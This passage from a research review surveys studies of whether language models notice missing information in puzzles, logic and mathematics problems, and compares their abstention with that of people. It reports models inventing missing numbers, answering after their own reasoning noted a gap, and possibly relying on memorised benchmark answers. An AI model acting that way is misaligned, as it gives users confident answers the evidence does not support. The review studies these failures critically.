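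The score can also miss damage when a deleted example was the only evidence for a grammar rule but each of its words appears elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge both problems, and used whole words because many of the 52 languages lack reliable software for splitting words into parts. The figure of 46 is therefore an estimate, and the true number of puzzles with an essential example could be lower or higher.

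### Few abstentions, and fewer because of the deletion

The prompt told the models to use only the information in the puzzle and to write "N/A" for any question they could not solve. The table gives the number of puzzles on which each model abstained or produced no output. An abstention is new if the model abstained on the altered copy of a puzzle but had answered the original.

| Model | 53 originals | 53 random deletions | 53 targeted deletions | New abstentions, of 106 copies |
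|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Majmudar and Filatova attribute the new abstentions to the deletions, but even Claude's 21 may be mostly due to chance. Eleven of them were on targeted copies. Claude abstained on both the original and the targeted copy of only 4 puzzles, and on 9 others it abstained on the original but answered the targeted copy, which had less information. An 11-to-9 split is about what chance would produce, as is the 10-to-8 split for the random deletions.

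The counts are also by puzzle, so they don't show whether a model declined the damaged question or a different one. This matters because most questions in a damaged puzzle still have an answer. If the two *hoti* questions in the Pali puzzle really were unanswerable, the ideal reply would be six translations and two abstentions.

For the same reason, a large drop in accuracy was unlikely. With abstentions scored as zero, targeted deletion lowered GPT-5.4's average score from 42.5% to 40.6%, Claude's from 31.3% to 29.3% and Gemini's from 73.0% to 66.2%. Only Gemini's drop was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

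The models found far more damage when they judged the puzzles instead of solving them. Majmudar and Filatova showed them each original with its answers, followed by the altered copy, and asked whether the answers were still valid. GPT-5.4 called 23 of the 53 targeted copies unsolvable, Claude 28 and Gemini 34. This task is much easier, since a model can compare the two versions and see what was removed. The result still suggests that GPT-5.4 could recognise some of the damage, although it abstained on only one targeted copy when solving.

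### Why Gemini did no worse on 21 puzzles

On 21 puzzles, Gemini judged a copy with clues deleted to be unsolvable but scored at least as well on it as on the original. Its score rose on seven of these, with the largest rises on Karelian, from 31% to 54% after a random deletion, and Cherokee, from 70% to 90% after a targeted one. The other 14 scores were unchanged, but one was zero on both versions, so it gives no evidence of how Gemini found its answers.

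Gemini may have memorized the puzzles and their answers, since the puzzles are on the olympiad's website. It may also already know some of the languages. The 21 include Swedish and Welsh, on which it got full marks with or without the supposedly essential example. When Majmudar and Filatova removed every example from all 53 puzzles, Gemini still scored 27.0%, GPT-5.4 17.3% and Claude 15.1%.

A model could also get the same result without any memory by using clues inside the words. In Permyak, a language of north-eastern European Russia, *purtnis* means "their knife" and *purtəla* means "for the sake of my knife". If one of these words is deleted, a solver can still find the stem *purt* in the other, but the Question Damage Score counts them as unrelated words. The Pali result fits this explanation too. Gemini answered seven of the eight questions correctly (88%) on all three versions, so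 it got at least one of the two *hoti* questions right without the third example, possibly by using the remaining clues.

Variation between runs probably also explains some of the 21, since Gemini attempted each version only once. On 14 puzzles its score fell after a deletion it had judged harmless, in one case from 100% to 60%, so a rise of 20 points on Cherokee isn't strong evidence of anything. Gemini judged 34 targeted copies unsolvable, and its score fell on 16 of them, which are not among the 21.

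Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to separate these explanations, but they suggest follow-up tests with newly written puzzles. An easier test would be to replace *hoti* with an invented word throughout the Pali puzzle. The model's answer would then show whether it was relying on memory (*hoti*) or on the text (the invented word).

### True, false or unknown

*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty with memorised answers by generating 2,880 problems. They use a simple form of first-order logic, where each rule is about the properties of one thing at a time. The model reads a set of premises and labels a conclusion true, false or unknown. Each label is correct for 960 problems.

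The generator makes unknown problems by using conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove, rather than by deleting clues. It builds a chain of rules that together amount to one long rule, such as "every student who passes the exam either graduates or starts a doctorate". If a student passes, it is true that she graduates or starts a doctorate, false that she does neither, and unknown whether she graduates, because the rule allows either outcome. The generator also makes unknown problems in the other direction. If the only fact given about a student is that she graduates, she may or may not have passed the exam.

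A language model then turned the formulas into English and back into formulas, and a theorem prover checked that the label was still correct. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

| Model | Correct on true | Correct on false | Correct on unknown | True called unknown | False called unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
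| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.4% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.1% | 90.3% | 83.2% | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.1% | 86.4% | 92.1% | 1.9% | 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 67.5% | 74.6% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 77.1% | 11.9% | 92.0% | 22.7% | 87.7% |

The two best models recognised nearly every undetermined conclusion and rarely abstained on a settled one. The last row shows why accuracy on settled conclusions matters too. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on undetermined conclusions, but it also called most of the false conclusions unknown, and its overall accuracy was 60%, compared with Claude's 80%.

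Models called false conclusions "unknown" much more often than true ones. In one example, the conclusion is that some animal builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. The premises imply that an animal without stripes and with webbed feet can't build nests, so the conclusion is false. GPT-5.4, even at high effort, replied that the premises neither establish such an animal nor rule one out. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models tend to reason forwards from the premises. That works if the conclusion is true, but showing that it is false may require assuming it and finding a contradiction. A model can therefore answer "unknown" because it hasn't finished the proof. To catch this error, grid-puzzle tests should include questions that the clues settle with a no, such as "Does Ben own the dog?"

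The opposite mistake, labeling an unknown conclusion true or false, sometimes came from outside knowledge. One problem has the false premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The premises don't settle the conclusion, but DeepSeek-V3.2 answered "true" because it used the fact that Mersenne numbers are one less than a power of two, and therefore odd. Its accuracy was 77.9% on problems about mathematics and 96.7% on problems about universities, although the underlying logic was the same. The mistake is understandable, and it is another reason to prefer puzzles about invented pet owners, where models have no outside knowledge to use.

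Zheng and colleagues also added up to 20 rules that had no effect on the answer. These lowered Claude's accuracy from 85.9% to 76.6%, but Gemini's only from 99.7% to 98.8%. The weakest reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 76.7% to 50.4%. When they added about the same length of meaningless filler instead, its accuracy was 75.7%, so the extra length caused almost none of the drop. This suggests that deleting a clue may make a puzzle easier mainly because the model has one fewer clue to consider.

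### Contradictory puzzles need a different proof

*HardcoreLogic* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models recognise unsolvable puzzles, but its results provide little evidence about whether models notice missing clues. Its 5,250 puzzles come from ten games, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and ZebraLogic, and 1,350 of them are unsolvable. Nearly all of the unsolvable puzzles have rules or clues that no solution can satisfy, although the paper describes them as a test of both inconsistent and insufficient information. In the ZebraLogic puzzles, for instance, the generator adds a conflicting clue, and in Binario, a grid of zeros and ones, it adds a digit that contradicts the only solution.

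The Minesweeper prompt gives a model no way to report that the clues don't determine whether a square is safe. It defines a puzzle as unsolvable if and only if the numbers contradict each other, and it requires the same mark for undetermined squares as for safe ones.

A contradiction can also be quicker to prove than missing information. Clues 1 to 3 of the three-house puzzle give Cara the dog, so if the extra clue "Cara owns the cat" is added, the solver can stop without looking at clue 4. If clue 4 is deleted instead, the solver has to find two complete arrangements that fit every remaining clue and give the fish different owners.

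A model that stops at the first arrangement that fits can do well on contradictory puzzles, because no arrangement fits them, and still fail to notice any of the deleted clues. A model that calls every hard puzzle unsolvable will also be right about the contradictory ones.

Liang and colleagues checked the reasoning behind a sample of correct "unsolvable" verdicts from four models. The stronger models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, usually gave a valid explanation. MiniMax-M1, the weakest, more often declared a puzzle unsolvable because it had failed to solve it. The prompts made this easy by mentioning that the puzzle might be unsolvable and specifying exactly how to say so.

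When models missed a contradiction, the stronger ones mostly made a reasoning error or ran out of space before finishing. The weaker ones more often repeated themselves endlessly or gave a solution they hadn't derived. Such a forced solution looks the same as a silent guess, but it always breaks a clue, so a program can detect it.

### Reconciling the scores

Only three of the studies bear directly on missing information, and they asked for very different things.

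| Study | Task | Replies allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Find the fact that would settle the answer | A question about one of about 38 properties, or stop asking | 49.9% correct at best on logic |
| Majmudar and Filatova | Translate phrases with an example missing | A translation or "N/A" | At most 21 new abstentions on 106 copies |
| Zheng and colleagues | Judge whether a conclusion follows | True, false or unknown | 99.0% correct at best on unknown problems |

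Some of the gap between the first and last rows is probably due to progress, because the models are more than a year apart, but the tasks are too different to show how much. Recognising that a conclusion is undetermined is easier than finding the fact that would determine it, and a random guess among three labels is right a third of the time.

The two 2026 studies both tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so model improvements can't explain the gap between their results. At high effort, GPT-5.4 labelled 99.0% of the unknown conclusions correctly, but it made no new abstentions on the olympiad copies. Part of the reason must be that many of those copies were still solvable, so answering was often correct. The answer options probably matter too. "Unknown" was one of three listed labels and was correct for a third of the problems, and models choose such an option more often when it is listed.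 "N/A" was an exception to the usual translation task, and most of the surrounding questions had ordinary answers.

A lack of reasoning is a less likely cause. The olympiad study used the models' default settings, which may have involved less reasoning than the high setting Zheng and colleagues used. But on the logic problems, turning reasoning off made GPT-5.4 answer "unknown" far more often, including when it shouldn't have.

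The models in both studies date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, so the specific failures may already be out of date. The tested models also had little room to improve on the logic problems. A more informative experiment would give current models the same problems without the "unknown" option, ask whether the conclusion is true, and count how often they volunteer that the premises don't determine the answer.

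## Results on mathematics problems, and how people compare

In most arithmetic word problems, the answer depends on a chain of quantities, each calculated from the one before. Deleting a link leaves a problem that still reads like a complete one but has no determined answer. Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, illustrates this with four statements about café prices:

| Statement | Equation |
|---|---|
| A burger is $14 | b = 14 |
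| Three eggs are $4 cheaper than two burgers | 3e = 2b − 4 |
| Three pies are $12 cheaper than three burgers | 3p = 3b − 12 |
| A sandwich is $13 cheaper than three eggs | s = 3e − 13 |

The question is what the sandwich costs. Two burgers cost $28, so three eggs cost $24 and the sandwich costs $11. The pies don't affect this, so the question could still be answered without the third statement.

Without the second statement, we know only that s = 3e − 13, where s is the price of the sandwich and e is the price of an egg. If an egg costs $7, the sandwich costs $8, and if an egg costs $9, the sandwich costs $14. A grid puzzle with a missing clue has a limited number of solutions, but this problem has infinitely many unless the reader assumes something about the prices. A model can still give a useful conditional answer by stating the sandwich's price in terms of the egg's.

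### Cutting a known chain

The program TreeCut generates problems like this one. It arranges the items in a tree, where each item has either a stated price or one statement linking it to an item already in the tree. So exactly one path of statements leads to each price. To make a problem unanswerable, the program deletes a statement on the path to the item in the question.

There is then one more item beyond the cut than there are statements about those items. The price of the item in the question can change slightly if the other prices beyond the cut change to match, so the answer is certain to be undetermined and nobody has to check the problem by hand. The program never deletes the last statement on the path, so the item in the question still appears elsewhere in the text.

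Ouyang published results in February 2025 for models that are now well out of date. Each model received 100 problems of each length and was told to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient. The table shows how often the models failed to answer "unknown" on the cut problems, with their accuracy on solvable problems of the same length in brackets.

| Statements in the chain | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
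|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% (99%) | 42% (100%) | 22% (95%) | 61% (95%) |
| 4 | 19% (94%) | 23% (100%) | 35% (82%) | 86% (86%) |
| 6 | 45% (85%) | 18% (100%) | 63% (83%) | 89% (80%) |
| 8 | 61% (84%) | 23% (100%) | 63% (76%) | 84% (68%) |

o3-mini solved every solvable problem, so poor arithmetic can't explain its failures on the cut ones. Surprisingly, it did worst on the shortest problems. Ouyang read 20 of those failures and found the same mistake in all of them: o3-mini had assumed that a dish costs the same at every restaurant. In one, it needed the price of a pizza and borrowed it from another restaurant. It then worked out that a lasagne cost $11, although the problem gave the other restaurant's lasagne as $6, so its own answer contradicted the assumption.

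Two of the printed replies from o3-mini state this assumption and call it common in such puzzles. TreeCut's scoring counts such a reply as a failure, just like a silent guess, so the 42% does not measure silent guessing alone.

GPT-4o did worse as the chains grew longer. In both of its failures printed in the paper, it confused a dish at one restaurant with the same dish at another, which happened to supply the missing link. It also failed more often when dish names included a restaurant. Some of the 61% may come from losing track of names rather than from failing to consider whether the information was sufficient.

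GPT-4o's failure rate also depended on where the cut was. On chains of eight statements, it failed on over 60% of problems when the cut was three to six steps from the question, but on fewer than 50% when it was one, two or seven steps away. A model that works backwards from the question soon reaches a nearby gap. A cut seven steps away removes the price that starts the chain, which is probably also easy to notice. Testers who use grid puzzles could record how far into the deduction the deleted clue comes, since the absence of some necessary clues may be easier to notice than the absence of others.

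### Longer replies from reasoning models

Fan and colleagues tested a wider range of models in April 2025 on 990 unanswerable problems, which they made in several ways:

- 50 formulas with undefined letters, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- 300 primary-school problems that end with a question from a different problem, so that a story about Paco's cookies asks how many pencils "she" has
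- 582 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, with one number removed
- 58 competition problems with one necessary condition removed

People checked the GSM8K problems and discarded any that were still solvable. The table gives abstention rates for the first three sets and the average length, in tokens, of replies to the GSM8K problems.

| Model | Formulas | Wrong question | Number removed | Length, original | Length, altered |
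|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 96.3% | 46.9% | 212 | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 98.3% | 44.0% | 246 | 219 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 78.0% | 99.0% | 55.7% | 348 | 838 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 76.0% | 93.0% | 23.7% | 384 | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 6.0% | 84.3% | 16.5% | 1,226 | 3,246 |
| s1.1-32B (reasoning) | 18.0% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 1,896 | 5,024 |

(The paper prints the same two lengths on original problems for s1.1-32B and another model, QwQ-32B, so one of those rows is probably a copying error.)

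Removing a number made the reasoning models' replies two to four times as long, while the other models' replies became slightly shorter. The longer replies didn't reliably lead the models to abstain. When asked only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and then answered 2.

How the problem was altered made at least as much difference as the type of model. GPT-4o noticed nearly all the mismatched questions but fewer than half of the missing numbers, and on the competition problems it abstained only 15.4% of the time. A question about pencils after a story about cookies is obviously out of place, whereas a missing number may not become apparent until the solver needs it. (The published percentages for the competition problems are all multiples of 1/52, so it seems that only 52 of the 58 were scored.)

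Reasoning models don't always abstain less than other models. On the problems with a number removed, o1 had the highest abstention rate of any model in the study whose score is clear from the published results. The models also come from different companies and differ in many ways besides reasoning. A better comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1-32B, which is the same model with extra training on reasoning. The abstention rate was 44% for Qwen2.5-32B and 16% for s1.1-32B.

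### Does reasoning training lower abstention?

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for this effect across a much broader range of questions. Their 2025 benchmark, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, on subjects from medicine to web searches. Scores varied widely by dataset, from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on MediQ, a medical set. Among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, size made almost no difference.

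The reasoning model s1.1-32B was compared with Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model it was built from, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was compared with the original Llama 3.3 70B. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often. They also abstained less on mathematics and science, the subjects the extra training had focused on. On these subjects, the training did help s1.1-32B answer more of the solvable questions correctly.

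A limit on reasoning length may have contributed to this result. The researchers stopped each model's reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and made it give a final answer. In Fan and colleagues' study, s1.1-32B's replies to problems with a number removed averaged over 5,000 tokens, so the limit probably interrupted many attempts before the model reached a conclusion. But the limit is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Kirichenko and colleagues raised it in stages from 512 to 4,096 tokens, s1.1-32B's abstention rate stayed about the same or fell, depending on the dataset. The results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

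*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions, allowing up to 10,000 tokens per reply. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining. Reasoning training usually improves accuracy, so part of this reversal must come from better answers, and its size overstates how much abstention suffered.

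All of these pairs involve open models, most of them small. There is fairly strong evidence that some kinds of reasoning training reduced abstention in such models. This evidence is much less informative about the largest commercial models, whose developers don't release matched versions, and o1's results are a reason for caution.

Kirichenko and colleagues gave models a system prompt (standing instructions) that described when to abstain, and abstention rose in both reasoning and ordinary models. Precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, did not fall significantly, but it barely drops even when models abstain too often. They consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

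### Removing one condition or all of them

AbstentionBench's version of GSM8K removes everything before the final question. In the café problem, this would leave only "How much does a sandwich cost?", with nothing to deduce the answer from. A model could reasonably reply with a typical café price, though that would be unhelpful as mathematics.

Removing only the statement about eggs leaves three statements that look useful, and the model must work out that they don't lead to the sandwich. A high score on the first version therefore doesn't show that a model would notice a single missing condition. AbstentionBench also includes Sun and colleagues' altered word problems, which are closer to a deletion test because they keep most of the original text. Raising the reasoning limit lowered s1.1-32B's abstention on those problems but made little difference when the whole context was missing, which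 is another reason not to combine the two scores.

### Flawed problems from mathematicians

School problems are easy for current models, so a test of missing information at that level may soon be easy too. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) published a harder set. They paid mathematicians to write new problems for a benchmark and rejected some submissions because the problem contradicted itself, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. They turned 99 of the rejected problems into a separate test. A model gets a mark only if it points out that the problem has no well-defined answer. A refusal that doesn't engage with the mathematics counts as wrong.

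Each model tried each problem three times. The table shows the average score on the flawed problems, the share of them that the model diagnosed at least once, and the average score on 340 valid problems at graduate or research level.

| Model | Flawed, average | Flawed, at least once in three | Valid problems, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 49.5% | 73.7% | 9.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 60.6% | 11.3% |
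| GPT-5 | 43.1% | 61.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.4% | 50.5% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 33.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 2.7% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

How well a model solved hard problems did not reliably predict how well it spotted flawed ones. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored highest on the flawed problems but solved fewer than a third as many valid ones as Gemini 3 Pro. The models were also inconsistent. GLM-5 diagnosed 74% of the flawed problems at least once but succeeded on only half of its attempts, so on many problems it found the flaw in one attempt and missed it in another.

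More computation helped only on the valid problems. With greater reasoning effort and five times the space, gpt-oss-120b solved 29.7% of the valid problems at least once in three attempts, up from 18.5%. The equivalent figure for the flawed problems fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, a difference of only five problems, which is too small to show that the extra reasoning did harm.

These scores are only loosely comparable with those from deletion tests. Nobody removed a condition from a valid problem, so there are no matched pairs. The 99 problems also mix missing assumptions with contradictions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems introduced the flaws by accident and did not notice them, so the flaws are more realistic than most deliberate deletions and probably harder to find.

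The models in the table date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The closest result for a newer model comes from Yang and Wang's mechanics problems, where Claude Opus 5 rejected between 12 and 29 of 30 flawed problems, depending on the run. Small open models could still do badly in August 2026. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on solvable problems scored 8.8 on Sun and colleagues' altered problems, while a version also trained on problems with missing premises scored 51.5.

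### People on the same kinds of question

To see how people compare with models, Tsvilodub and colleagues ran an experiment as a reference point for a method of training models to abstain. They recruited 126 people online and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. The experiment used twelve school mathematics problems from QuestBench and GSM8K and twelve common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Half of the 24 questions were answerable.

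Each person answered six questions. For each one, they first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed either the answer or an explanation of what was wrong with the question. Some questions were worth more points towards a small bonus, to test whether a larger reward would make people more careful.

People recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, but they were better at recognising answerable ones. The difference came mainly from the mathematics problems. This could mean missing information is hard to notice, or that people choose "Answerable" when they aren't sure.

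People took about as long on questions with missing information as on answerable ones. The estimated difference was close to zero, but the uncertainty allowed for a difference of perhaps 10 or 20%. On the mathematics problems, people were slightly quicker when information was missing. Harder answerable problems tended to take longer than easy ones, but difficulty had no clear effect on the time spent on unanswerable ones. This may be because people stopped once they noticed that information was missing instead of working through the rest of the problem.

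All seven reasoning models in the comparison abstained less reliably than the people did. The models' replies to unanswerable questions were at least as long as those to answerable ones, and probably longer, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they noticed.

People and models also seemed to make different mistakes, although the researchers looked at only a limited number of replies. People sometimes filled a gap from their own situation. For example, someone asked who the prime minister is might name the one in their own country. Models more often made up a missing number, such as a typical number of students on a campus, and calculated with it.

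### Limits of the comparison

The study doesn't show that people would beat a current frontier model, because the models it tested had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models are thought to have.

The set of questions was also very small, and only six of the 24 were mathematics problems with a missing number. The unanswerable common-sense questions had a false premise, an unclear intention or no known answer, rather than a deleted clue. The comparison between easy and hard mathematics problems used about three questions of each kind, so one oddly worded question could change the result.

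The people also had more help than the models. They first saw an example of each type of question, and a reminder of what "Not definitively answerable" meant stayed on the screen. Tsvilodub and colleagues included the examples because people might hesitate to abstain in an experiment. The people chose between two buttons, while the models got a warning but had to write their answers freely, and another model judged whether they had abstained. The effect of an "unknown" option on models suggests that choosing a button is easier than raising a problem unprompted. The people answered 24 questions that the researchers had selected for sounding natural, while the models answered 1,000.

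### The age of the captain

Classroom studies show that people may answer a question that has no answer if nobody warns them that this is possible. In 1841 the novelist Gustave Flaubert sent his sister a mock problem that described a ship's cargo, passengers and the wind, then asked for the captain's age. Around 1980, a group at a French institute for research on mathematics teaching gave primary-school children a simpler version. IREM de Grenoble's *Quel est l'âge du capitaine?* reports that 97 pupils, mostly about seven to nine years old, were told that a boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Of these, 76 used the numbers in the problem to work out an age. The researchers had expected the children to consider whether the information fitted the question.

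Later work found the same tendency in older children. Jiménez and Verschaffel gave pupils in the first six years of school four unusual word problems, one of which had no solution. For that problem, 18.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 37.9% across all four. They connect such mistakes with beliefs that children pick up from ordinary school mathematics: every problem has a solution, the solution is a single number, and it is found by calculating with all the numbers given.

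On this account, a child who answers "36" may be giving the kind of answer that school problems normally require, without believing that sheep and goats determine a captain's age. In *La construction de réponses à des problèmes impossibles*, Schubauer-Leoni and Ntamakiliro (1994) studied this influence in 10- and 11-year-olds as a "contract", the unspoken expectations between a pupil and a teacher or experimenter. They also distinguished what children think privately from what they answer publicly, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a child noticed nothing.

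The captain problem never had a condition connecting the animals to the captain's age, so it isn't a deletion item. It is more like Fan and colleagues' story about cookies that ends with a question about pencils. GPT-4o abstained on 96% of those mismatched problems in 2025, while nearly four in five of the French pupils given the captain problem calculated an age. But GPT-4o missed more than half of the problems with a single number removed. None of these classroom studies tested children on that subtler kind of gap.

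## Why models answer anyway

If a model is given the three-house puzzle without clue 3 and answers that Cara owns the dog, it may have found one arrangement that fits and stopped there. It may also have looked for another arrangement and missed it, or noticed that the dog could also be Ben's and named Cara regardless. Or it may have memorized the answer to the complete puzzle. The reply is the same in all four cases, so finding the cause takes further experiments.

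### Stopping at the first solution

In November 2026, Hou and Tang measured how often models return the same solution when several are correct. They used the 48 ZebraLogic puzzles with clues removed and 72 symbolic problems. Each symbolic problem has five items to assign to five values, a list of values each item can't have, and two, four or six solutions. They mainly tested Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B and gpt-oss-20b, and ran some of the tests on the larger gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered every problem 32 times.

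| Problems | Share of valid replies giving the most frequent solution | Share if the model chose evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Symbolic, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| ZebraLogic, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

(The last column is higher than 50%, 17% and 25% because one solution usually comes out ahead by luck in 32 random choices.)

A model might favour one solution because it can't produce the others. Hou and Tang tested this by adding information that left only one solution, and repeated the test for every solution of every problem. The models then gave the remaining solution in 95 to 100% of replies on the symbolic problems, on average, and in 77 to 100% on ZebraLogic. On ZebraLogic, they produced the rarely chosen solutions about as reliably as their usual one. So the models could produce the other solutions, at least with help. But the extra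 information also makes a problem easier, so this doesn't show that a model had considered those solutions the first time.

### A small search by hand

Hou and Tang propose that models answer anyway because they behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution. In a smaller puzzle, Ann, Ben and Cara live in houses 1 to 3, Ben does not live in house 3, and Cara does not live in house 1. Three arrangements fit (Ann-Ben-Cara, Ben-Ann-Cara and Ben-Cara-Ann, listed from house 1 to house 3), so the search order can determine which one a model reports.

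The search places one person at a time in the first free house the clues allow, and goes back a step if there is none.

| People placed in this order | Houses tried in this order | Steps | First solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 1, 2, 3 | Ann 1, Ben 2, Cara 3 | Ann-Ben-Cara |
| Ben, Cara, Ann | 1, 2, 3 | Ben 1, Cara 2, Ann 3 | Ben-Cara-Ann |
| Ann, Ben, Cara | 3, 2, 1 | Ann 3, Ben 2, Cara has no house; Ben 1, Cara 2 | Ben-Cara-Ann |
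| Ben, Cara, Ann | 3, 2, 1 | Ben 2, Cara 3, Ann 1 | Ann-Ben-Cara |

The order Ben, Cara, Ann starts with the people who have the fewest options, since Ben and Cara each have two possible houses and Ann has three. In any order, the search ends with a complete arrangement that breaks no clue, and that arrangement alone doesn't show that others also fit the clues.

To test the explanation, Hou and Tang generated 48 new symbolic problems and presented each in four ways. Before running the models, they recorded the solutions predicted by two searches, one in name order and one that starts with the fewest options. Where the predictions differed, 42 to 48% of the main models' replies matched the fewest-options search and only 11 to 16% matched name order.

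When Hou and Tang reversed the order in which a ZebraLogic prompt listed the names, nationalities and other values, the share of replies giving the solution predicted for the new order rose by 33 to 41 percentage points. Telling the models which search order to use raised the share giving the corresponding solution by 27 to 54 points.

The explanation covers only part of the behaviour. Even in the test on new symbolic problems, about 40% or more of replies matched neither search. The item with the fewest options is also the one that appears in the most facts, so the models may just start with whatever the text mentions most. On ZebraLogic, three search orders lead to the same solution in 41 of the 48 puzzles, so it is hard to tell which one a model resembles. Hou and Tang present the searches as predictions of the models' output, not descriptions of their internal calculations.

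A bigger limitation for clue-deletion tests is that the prompts accepted any solution, and the symbolic prompts also included an instruction not to give several final answers. The experiments can therefore explain which answer a model gives when it answers, but not whether it would have abstained if the prompt had allowed it.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Some models write in their reasoning that information is missing and then give a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measured how often this happens in two reasoning models before any extra training. These are the results on underspecified questions:

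| Outcome | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning does not recognise the gap; model answers | 47.1% | 54.7% |
| Reasoning recognises the gap; model answers | 31.8% | 26.7% |
| Model abstains | 21.1% | 18.6% |

(The split assumes that every abstaining model had recognised the gap, which was true of all 200 abstaining replies that the researchers checked by hand.)

So between a third and two fifths of the unsupported answers came after the model had recognised the problem. The rest need another explanation.

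A language model judged whether the reasoning recognised the gap, and it agreed with human labels on 95.7% of 300 replies. But the judge's prompt stated that the question lacked necessary information, and the human guidelines accepted implicit recognition, so a doubt that the tested model soon dismissed may have counted as recognition. The human guidelines also treated a reply that filled the gap with an assumption as an answer, so some of these answers may have stated their assumption openly. The method can't detect whether the tested model registered a gap that it never wrote about.

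The models abstained far more often after recognising a gap when the prompt told them to check first whether they had all the necessary information, and to say so if they didn't. With this prompt, Qwen3-30B recognised the gap in 72.8% of cases and abstained in 65.8%. It abstained on about 90% of the questions where it recognised the gap, up from 40%, and the DeepSeek model's rate rose from 41% to 93%. Both models could evidently act on a recognised gap once the prompt made clear that abstaining was expected. This suggests they answer out of habit, which may come from training that rewards definite answers. The prompt did less for recognition itself, since the DeepSeek model still missed 43.5% of the gaps.

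### Interrupting the reasoning

Telling models they may abstain doesn't always stop them from giving unsupported answers. Liu and colleagues told five small reasoning models not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem lacked information. The models still gave many unsupported answers, and many replies reached the length limit without a conclusion.

The researchers interrupted these failed replies at many points and asked for an immediate answer, to test whether the models had detected that information was missing. In more than half of the unfinished replies, the model answered "I don't know" at least once. The same happened in a notable share of the replies that ended in a made-up answer.

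This measure is generous, because a long reply is interrupted many times and one "I don't know" is enough. When the researchers asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but they could tell from the request that something was wrong. When interrupted, models that went on to answer said "I don't know" less often and with less confidence than models that abstained. This looks more like a passing doubt than a firm conclusion that the model didn't state.

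### Reading the internal activity

Liu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while it reasons, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and for most models it classified over 80% of problems correctly by the end, where guessing would give 50%. It also worked on a second set of problems it had not trained on.

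The result shows that the model's internal activity contains information about whether a problem is answerable, but not that the model uses this information in choosing a reply. The probe may also be detecting what the model has already written, such as a sentence stating that a price is missing. This would explain why the probe's accuracy rises during the reasoning, but it would also mean that the probe reveals little that we couldn't learn by reading the text.

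When the probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, the researchers inserted a warning that information might be missing and an order to stop if it was. This raised the share of cases in which R1-Distill-Llama-8B said "I don't know" from 30% to 78%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the order.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, before each model wrote its first word. Each layer of a model adds to a running total, and the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next word. The researchers took the highest score among words that don't typically begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score among words that do, such as "Unfortunately" or "Cannot". A positive difference means that the model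 leans towards answering, and a negative one that it leans towards abstaining. The sign of the difference matched what the model did in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

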